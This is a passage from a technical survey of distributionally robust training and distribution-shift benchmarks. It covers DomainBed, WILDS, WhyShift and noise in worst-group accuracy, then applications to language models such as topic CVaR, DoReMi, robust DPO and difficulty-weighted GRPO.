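Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four cheapest DomainBed datasets and took the other methods' results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. These are the accuracies on the three besides Colored MNIST, with standard errors:

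| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |

Averaged over all four datasets, V-REx and ERM differ by less than 0.1 points. The standard errors come from three repetitions, too few to estimate them well. Allowing for this, the 95 percent interval for the difference between V-REx and ERM on Office-Home is −0.8 ± 2.0 points. The interval of 0.0 for IRM on VLCS only means that three runs happened to give matching results.

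More repetitions may not reveal an advantage. GOOD's *Leaderboard* compares methods on graph data over ten runs each. On molecules with unfamiliar structures, ERM scored 69.55 with a standard deviation of 2.39, V-REx 69.34 (3.54) and group DRO 68.15 (2.84). With only one run each, any of them could have come first. Some differences on the leaderboard are larger than the noise, such as a domain-adversarial network's lead of about 3 points over ERM on both shifts in molecule size.

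### Real shifts and pretrained models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that their own datasets are realistic. Anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons, they point out, and they suggest hospitals and cities as better domains. The WILDS collection, which Koh and colleagues released later in 2020, contains shifts of this sort. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe three of its tasks:

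| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW: classify satellite images | Images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region |
| iWildCam: identify animals | Photographs from some camera traps | Photographs from other camera traps |
| Camelyon17: detect tumour tissue | Slides from some hospitals | Slides from another hospital, with different staining and imaging |

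Pretraining makes it harder to say whether a test domain is new. Most DomainBed networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem requires an unseen test domain but does not mention pretrained weights. On PACS, ERM scored 97.8 percent when photographs were the held-out domain, compared with 78.0 for cartoons and 79.1 for sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but ImageNet pretraining also exposes a network to many of them. For models trained on images from the web, such as CLIP, a developer often cannot tell whether the training data included sketches and cartoons.

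Pretraining on sketches is not a problem if the goal is only to classify sketches, but it complicates claims about a training method, because the model's accuracy may come from the pretraining. A fair comparison starts the robust method and ERM from the same weights.

Models pretrained on very large datasets can still rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions designed around such correlations, and the best model scored 37.9 percent. That score doesn't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, researcher Olawale Salaudeen disputes the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

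### Whether new accuracy tracks old accuracy

Training-domain validation would work well if the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data also had the highest on new data. Miller and colleagues found that this is often nearly true. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on data like its training set. With both axes rescaled, the points usually fell close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The share of variation that the line explained ($R^2$) was 0.996 for a new version of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for FMoW. Different settings, longer training and more data usually changed both accuracies together, so the models stayed close to the line.

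The line usually lies below equality, so accuracy falls on new data, but predictably. Miller and colleagues reproduce this with a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S),$$

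where $\mathrm{acc}_S$ and $\mathrm{acc}_T$ are the accuracies on source and target, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy on the source gets about 72 percent on the target, and one with 95 percent gets about 87.5. The random direction hardly matters, because in many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. The result fails if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction.

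Under some real shifts, accuracy on new data does not follow a linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data. On Camelyon17, models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on the new one, and much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. On iWildCam, a linear fit explained 88 percent of the variation for networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54 percent for networks trained from scratch. A developer who selects by validation accuracy would do well on the satellite images but could end up with a model that performs at chance on the new hospital.

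Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the lines to flaws in the benchmarks, though the lines can also be read as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that under these conditions accuracy on new data should not rise strongly with accuracy on old data. Colored MNIST is the clearest example of such a shift, because a classifier that uses colour does better in training than one that uses shape, but much worse in the test. Most popular benchmarks do show a strong positive correlation, and Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot be used to test whether removing spurious correlations helps. In a later version of the paper, they recommend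 building tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

Their argument weakens the DomainBed result as evidence against robust training, because ERM may have done well there only because its shortcuts still worked in the test domains. But the argument doesn't show that robust training works, and a developer who keeps only the benchmarks where shortcuts fail has chosen the shifts on which robust methods are most likely to outperform ERM. If the deployment shift resembles the one in FMoW, carefully tuned ERM is still a good choice.

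Within a single benchmark, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do better on some new examples and worse on others. Suppose one model is 80 percent accurate on familiar data and another is 90 percent accurate. On half of the new examples they score 60 and 80 percent, and on the other half 60 and 50 percent. The second model has the higher overall accuracy on new examples, 65 percent to 60, but does worse on half of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to look for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. Because the method searches for examples with this pattern, some of the pattern could be due to chance, and the convincing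 check is whether it holds for models that the search did not use. They also report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which chance alone would not produce.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why robust methods can win on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST but not on DomainBed. The spurious signal in the first two is simple and changes strongly between groups or domains, so it is easy to find. Shifts like those in DomainBed are subtle and involve many features at once. A developer who cannot name a suspected shortcut is probably closer to the DomainBed case.

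*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten algorithms that predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data. It tested them on 29 datasets and concluded that existing algorithms do not handle diverse natural shifts well, so she may not be able to avoid the dispute by using them.

### Concept shift in tabular data

Image benchmarks mostly contain covariate shift, because people assign the labels by looking at the image. Tabular data about people is more likely to contain other kinds of shift, because it often omits something that affects the outcome. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark built from census and traffic data, to measure how common each kind of shift is.

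One method splits a model's loss of accuracy into parts by comparing the source and target domains on inputs that both contain. If the input densities are $p$ and $q$, the shared density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is small wherever either domain has few examples. Suppose a model is 82 percent accurate on the source, 81 percent on shared inputs with source labels, 73 percent on shared inputs with target labels and 71 percent on the target. Of the 11 points lost, the 8 lost between 81 and 73 percent are due to concept shift. The calculation needs labelled target data, so it explains a failure after it has happened.

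Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In their introduction they attribute 80 percent of these drops mainly to concept shift, but in a later section they report that it causes over half of the loss in 87.2 percent of them. By either figure, concept shift is the main cause of large losses in these data. The figures do not cover milder shifts, and most of the data come from the United States.

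They then trained 22 types of model with 200 settings each on eight shifts. They created the last shift by changing the mix of ages.

| Shift | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 percent | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65 percent | 0.50 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 percent | 0.37 |
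| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 percent | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 percent | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60 percent | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13 percent | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0 percent | 0.84 |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well only in the last two rows, where covariate shift dominates. In the other six rows, a larger share of concept shift does not reliably come with a weaker correlation between the two, as the taxi and accident data show.

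DRO did not solve the problem. Its accuracy varied widely with its settings, and the ranking of all methods changed from one shift to the next. An f-divergence ball allows concept shift, because it can give different weights to two people with the same record and different incomes. But it covers shifts in every direction, and the shift to Puerto Rico's labour market is only one of them. Methods that correct for class imbalance or unfairness performed about as well as XGBoost, the tree-based method they build on. Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set from the target helps a great deal.

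In one case study, better inputs helped more than any change of objective. XGBoost's accuracy at predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 was 81.7 percent in California but only 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for how well the person speaks English narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 81.8 and 79.7 percent. Without that feature, the difference between the two places had appeared as concept shift.

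Later benchmarks cover more tabular datasets. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* introduces 15 tasks from areas such as finance and healthcare. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 pairs of places and warns that source data may provide little information about the target when the labelling changes, as the impossibility theorems also show.

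WhyShift also gives a useful way to tell a failure of transfer from a hard target. Relative regret compares the source model $f_S$ with the best model for the target:

$$\frac{\epsilon_T(f_S)}{\min_f\epsilon_T(f)}-1.$$

If the source model misclassifies 30 percent of the target data and the best model for that data misclassifies 29 percent, the regret is only 3 percent, and no robust method could improve much on the source model. Liu and colleagues found small regrets in several popular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, when they trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest. Those datasets are therefore weak tests of robustness to concept shift.

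### The noise in worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is usually measured on the smallest group, so it is noisier than average accuracy. If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of a group, its accuracy measured on $n$ test examples from that group has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 90 percent accuracy and 100 examples, this is 3 percentage points. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval, which Miller and colleagues use because it stays valid for small samples, runs from about 82 to 95 percent. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus one point would take about 3,500 examples. If many examples come from the same slide or camera, the true uncertainty is larger.

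Taking the minimum accuracy across groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If every group has a true accuracy of 90 percent and 100 test examples, at least one group will usually score below 90 percent by chance, so the minimum will usually be too low.

| Number of groups | Average worst-group accuracy measured |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent |
| 2 | 88 percent |
| 4 | 87 percent |
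| 10 | 85 percent |

The bias is largest when the model is equally accurate on all groups, which is what group DRO tries to achieve. A model with accuracies of 88, 99, 99 and 99 percent on four such groups has a measured worst-group accuracy that averages about 88 percent, because the same group is nearly always the worst. On average it therefore appears to beat a model with 90 percent accuracy on all four groups, although its true worst-group accuracy is lower.

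Choosing the setting with the best validation score makes that score, on average, higher than the model's true accuracy. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 90 percent on a group with 100 validation examples, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 96 percent. The effect is usually smaller because models scored on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. Correcting it requires a test set that played no part in selection.

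When two models are tested on the same examples, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that in a group of 100 examples, only the new model is right on 8 and only the old one is right on 5. The new model is 3 points ahead, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the result is no evidence of an improvement. This standard error covers only the noise from the choice of test examples. Results also vary between training runs, which can be measured by repeating the training, and between domains.

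### Judging a claim

Readers can check a claim of robustness in the following order. The first two checks matter most, because a failure in either can explain the entire reported gain.

| Ask for | What its absence usually hides |
|---|---|
| ERM with the same pretrained weights, data augmentation and number of settings tried, plus simple group balancing if the method uses group labels | A poorly tuned baseline |
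| The data used to choose settings and the stopping time | Tuning on the test domain |
| The information each method received, including unlabelled target data and group labels | A comparison between methods solving different problems |
| Accuracy on each held-out domain, and whether familiar accuracy predicts it | One complete failure averaged with easy successes, or a test that shortcuts pass |
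| The exact version of the dataset and what the pretraining data contained | An easier task, or a test domain the model has already seen |
| Accuracy of a model trained on the target itself | A target that is hard for every model, or one with little room for improvement |
| Five to ten repetitions of the whole procedure, including selection | A lucky run |
| The size of each group, with intervals from an untouched test set | A difference of a few examples |

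Versions of a dataset that share a name can differ so much that their scores are not comparable. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a network trained on grey images of Colored MNIST reaches 93 percent accuracy, but in the usual version the flipped labels limit any such network to 75 percent.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), a recent example to check against the table, reports gains over ERM of 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. The CelebA gain means that ERM scored at most 50.5 percent there, whereas Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7 percent on CelebA and 85.5 on Waterbirds. These figures do not refute the claim, because target accuracy in an adaptation task can differ from worst-group accuracy, but they make ERM's tuning the first thing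 to check. The method also uses unlabelled target data and ERM does not, so a comparison with other adaptation methods is fairer. The paper includes several, some of which did worse than ERM. Target data were extremely scarce in these experiments, so a reader should also check whether anyone used target labels to choose the settings. Even a few dozen labels would help with that choice, and a developer with only unlabelled data would have none.

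## How the objectives are applied to language models

The data used to train language models falls into natural groups. Pretraining text comes from sources such as web pages, books and code, and feedback on a model's answers comes from people who may want different things. Researchers have applied worst-case objectives to both kinds of data, and more recently to reinforcement learning.

### Worst-case loss over topics

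A language model's loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed that adding training text can raise perplexity. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding nine news sentences for every review sentence raised perplexity on new reviews to 43, although the training data contained as many reviews as before.

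CVaR over individual sentences gave worse results, with a perplexity above 80, because the worst fraction of sentences can consist entirely of garbled text. Oren and colleagues therefore let only the proportions of topics vary. They used a topic model to sort the sentences into ten topics by vocabulary. The uncertainty set of their method, topic CVaR, contains every mixture in which no topic has more than $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data.

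The loss also needed changing. On a topic with distribution $P_z$, the expected loss of a model $p_\theta$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(P_z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P_z)$ is the loss of the best possible model, so training can reduce only the loss above it. Suppose the data contain recipes and lists of random digits. The model's loss on the digits is already ln 10 ≈ 2.30 per digit, the lowest possible, while its loss on the recipes is 2.0 per word and could fall to 1.5. The digits have the higher raw loss, so training concentrates on them, where it can't reduce the loss. Subtracting the entropy leaves 0 for the digits and 0.5 for the recipes, so the weight goes to the recipes. REx has a similar problem when some domains have noisier labels than others.

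Oren and colleagues estimated each topic's entropy with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy than reviews. The correction also changes the guarantee. For any mixture $T$ of the groups,

$$R_T(\theta)\le R_T^{\mathrm{ref}}+\max_i\big(R_i(\theta)-R_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $R^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the loss of the baseline model. This limits how far the model can fall behind the baseline on the target, but its loss there can still be high.

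When Yelp reviews made up 10 percent of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on Yelp reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, compared with ordinary training. Hotel reviews resemble Yelp reviews but are not a mixture of the training topics, so some of the benefit extended beyond the uncertainty set.

Oren and colleagues compared topic CVaR with ordinary training and early stopping, but not with simple rebalancing, which would have been an informative baseline. For stability, they never set $\alpha$ below 0.2, so a group with 10 percent of the data can receive at most half the weight. Suppose reviews made up 10 percent of the data and news the rest. If reviews had the higher corrected loss, the method with $\alpha = 0.2$ would weight the two topics equally, as rebalancing does. A target made up only of reviews would lie outside the uncertainty set.

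### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose the proportions of pretraining data. Their main experiment treats the 22 sources of The Pile, a public text collection, as domains. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss, which is its loss minus the reference model's. Keep the average domain weights from this run and discard the proxy.
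3. Sample data in these proportions and train the large model on them in the ordinary way.

The second step solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{i}\big(R_i(\theta)-R_i(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The proxy model starts untrained, but its excess loss on near-random text is low from the start because even the reference model does little better than guessing. Its excess loss on very predictable text falls quickly. Most of the weight therefore goes to domains that a model can learn, but only slowly.

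The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion, so the first two steps took 8 percent as much computation as the third. Average accuracy on five language tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, rose from 20.0 to 26.6 percent. The large model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Including the small models, training to that point took about 46 percent of the baseline's computation.

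Xie and colleagues also tested raw loss in place of excess loss, with a main model of 280 million parameters. The resulting model did worse than the baseline on all 22 domains. Its log-perplexity on the worst domain was 2.66, compared with 2.39 for the baseline and 2.19 with excess loss.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every domain, including those that received less data. A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. Three domains use a vocabulary of three words. The first always repeats one word, the second uses the words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third uses them equally often. The learner starts by giving every word equal probability, which is already correct for the third domain, and it needs few examples of the first. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. With 500 examples, moving from equal shares to these weights lowers the expected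 squared error on the second domain from 0.0027 to 0.0015, and the errors on the other two fall as well.

### How far to trust the DoReMi weights

The weights depend heavily on the size of the proxy.

| | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 percent | 60.6 percent | 12.0 percent |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 percent | 10.2 percent | 32.9 percent |
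| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 14.6 percent |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 percent | 7.0 percent | 9.6 percent |
| arXiv | 10.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Average accuracy of the 8B model | 20.0 percent | 26.6 percent | 22.4 percent |

Proxies of 70 and 150 million parameters gave gains of 1.1 and 2.5 points, so the reported gain of 6.5 points is the largest from the four proxies tested. The domain weights from all four still beat the default proportions. The 1-billion-parameter proxy was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains, which suggests that group DRO worked poorly at that scale. Its domain weights were useful anyway, so the experiment is better evidence for changing the proportions than for worst-case training.

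The baseline's log-perplexity is between 1.58 and 1.71 on every domain, even though the domains include source code, court opinions and chat logs. This narrow range also needs explaining, because the argument for excess loss depends on domains differing considerably in how predictable they are.

The comparison on The Pile used the collection's default proportions as the baseline. Xie and colleagues used equal proportions as the baseline only on another dataset, GLaM, where one round of DoReMi was about as accurate as the baseline. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's proportions, matched the accuracy of proportions that earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

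Deployment data are unlikely to be an exact mixture of the domains that DoReMi weights. A user's request to an assistant differs from a web page or a court opinion, and new text covers events that happened after the training data were collected. Even for exact mixtures, the worst-case guarantee does not apply to the large model, which trains with fixed domain weights. DoReMi is best judged as a way to choose data proportions with little compute.

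### What varies in preference data

After pretraining, developers often tune a model on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to a prompt $x$ and choose the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these choices with the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

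Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability of a response is given by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ before this training and by $\pi_\theta$ after it. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other one.

A robust version has to specify what may change between training and use.

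| What may change | Uncertainty set | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Mixtures of annotator groups | Each annotator's group |
| The prompts | Mixtures of tasks or difficulty levels | Task labels or measured success rates |
| The preference data as a whole | Distributions close to the training data | A radius |

Worst-case training cannot reconcile groups with opposite preferences if the model cannot distinguish the groups. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer a short answer and 20 percent prefer a long one. DPO trains the model to predict a preference for the short answer with probability 0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. Minimising the worst group's loss makes the model predict either preference with probability 0.5, so both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the model learns no preference.

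### Groups of annotators

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this conflict by including the group in the prompt. Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}[\ell],$$

where $D_g$ contains the preferences of group $g$ and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name or description added. The model can then give each group a different answer, and the worst-case objective protects groups whose preferences are rare or hard to learn. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' image classifiers, the model needs the group label when it is used as well as in training.

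Ramesh and colleagues update the group weights much as group DRO does. They also apply the method to identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one to reduce overfitting. They compared the robust methods with simple rebalancing by group size in simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs. When the groups differed only in size, the robust methods did slightly better than rebalancing, except in one variant where robust IPO matched it exactly. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, the robust methods had a clearly lower worst-group loss. However, robust IPO sometimes overfitted and then chose worse actions for the worst group than ordinary IPO did.

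The test of robust IPO on real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The language model Gemma-2B had to predict the most popular answer to a question in a named country. Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO. Robust IPO gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so rebalancing by size would have reduced its weight. The experiment did not include rebalancing, so the two methods have yet to be compared on real opinions.

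The test sets are also small, with a tenth of the data, or about 57 questions for Egypt and 71 for Japan. With 57 questions and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is 6 percentage points.

Data from a deployment in the same five countries could plausibly be a mixture of these groups, but data from a sixth country might not be. Training on each country's most popular answer also hides disagreement within that country, such as a 51 to 49 percent split. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

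### Distributions close to the preference data

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do not use groups. They treat the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice as one example $z$ and minimise the worst expected loss near the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

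The distance $D$ is either the Wasserstein distance or the KL divergence. Solving either problem exactly is impractical for a large model, so Xu and colleagues use approximations. The Wasserstein version (WDPO) adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the example. The KL version (KLDPO) weights each example in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, so a smaller $\tau$ emphasizes high losses more.

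For a simplified class of models, the proven upper bound on the error in the robust parameters falls as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for DPO. The proof leaves open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

The experiment closest to the problem of changing preferences used GPT-2 and artificial preferences that mixed fear and anger. The training mixture gave fear a weight of 0.9 and anger 0.1, and the tests gradually shifted the weight to anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but became much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable.

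Xu and colleagues also trained Llama models on preferences from an automatic scoring model and tested them on standard benchmarks. These are scores in percent:

| Benchmark | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55 | 74 | 62 | 75 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 24 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 36 | 35 | 44 | 36 |

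The gains on instructions and mathematics are large, but the 8B model lost 8 points on multistep reasoning. These benchmarks measure ability, so they are weak evidence about robustness to different users. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training. DPO's score of 3 percent on mathematics could mean that DPO damaged the model and KLDPO damaged it less.

The 3B model used $\tau=0.005$. Taken literally, the weighting formula gives an example about 22,000 times as much weight as one whose loss is 0.05 lower. Nearly all the weight in a batch can go to one example, which may be mislabeled.

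Whether the uncertainty set covers real users depends on who supplied the data. The KL version can only reweight existing comparisons, so it can emphasise a minority's choices if the dataset contains some, but it cannot reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Without groups, the robust versions cannot be compared with simple rebalancing. Xu and colleagues compared them with DPO stopped at three different times, using the smallest Llama model, and both robust versions still followed instructions better.

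### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward for a correct answer. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares their rewards. If $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, its advantage is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}.$$

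Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' are −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to learn from the comparison. ("Group" here means attempts at one prompt. Ramesh and colleagues also abbreviate their method as GRPO, but the two are unrelated.)

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, define the groups by prompt difficulty. They track how often the model solves each prompt at least once in eight attempts and sort the prompts into bins by this rate. Prompts change bins as the model improves. One version of the method, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. The other, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per prompt across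 bins while keeping the overall average fixed.

Three Qwen3 base models were trained on about 14,100 reasoning problems and evaluated on pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The table gives relative gains over ordinary GRPO.

| Model size | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 9.7 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 4B | 13.1 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 8B | 9.0 percent | 9.2 percent |

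A relative gain of 10 percent would raise pass@8 from 50 to 55 percent. The consistency across three sizes and two methods is encouraging. But ordinary GRPO samples prompts uniformly, so a comparison with it cannot establish whether worst-case weighting is better than giving each bin equal weight. The gains are also in average performance. Worst-bin accuracy would be hard to interpret here because the lowest bin contains, by definition, prompts the model seldom solves.

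A new set of problems could plausibly be a mixture of these difficulty levels. Its content could still be unfamiliar, because problems with the same success rate may need different knowledge.

The loss that sets the bin weights can also be a poor measure of difficulty. GRPO's advantages average zero for every prompt, whether the model solves one attempt in four or three in four. When the model has not changed since it made the attempts, the loss used by Panaganti and colleagues therefore contains no information about difficulty, only a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), which treats tasks as groups, warns that weights based on the GRPO loss can be systematically misleading and instead sets them from each task's average reward. Even then, strict worst-task training quickly put nearly all the weight on one task and neglected the others.

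### The worst responses to a prompt

CVaR can also apply to a model's own responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big],$$

where $Y$ is a random response to prompt $x$ and $G$ is its reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because high rewards are good, CVaR is now the average over the lowest fraction $\alpha$.

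This objective protects against unlucky response samples, but not against a change in users or prompts. It averages over the training prompts, so responses to a rare type of prompt can be poor without changing the average much. A developer who knows the prompt types can separately rebalance the training prompts.

Rare failures are also hard to find during training. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, four responses to a prompt will include a harmful one only 0.4 percent of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by training a separate sampler to produce low-reward responses, which the main model then learns to avoid.
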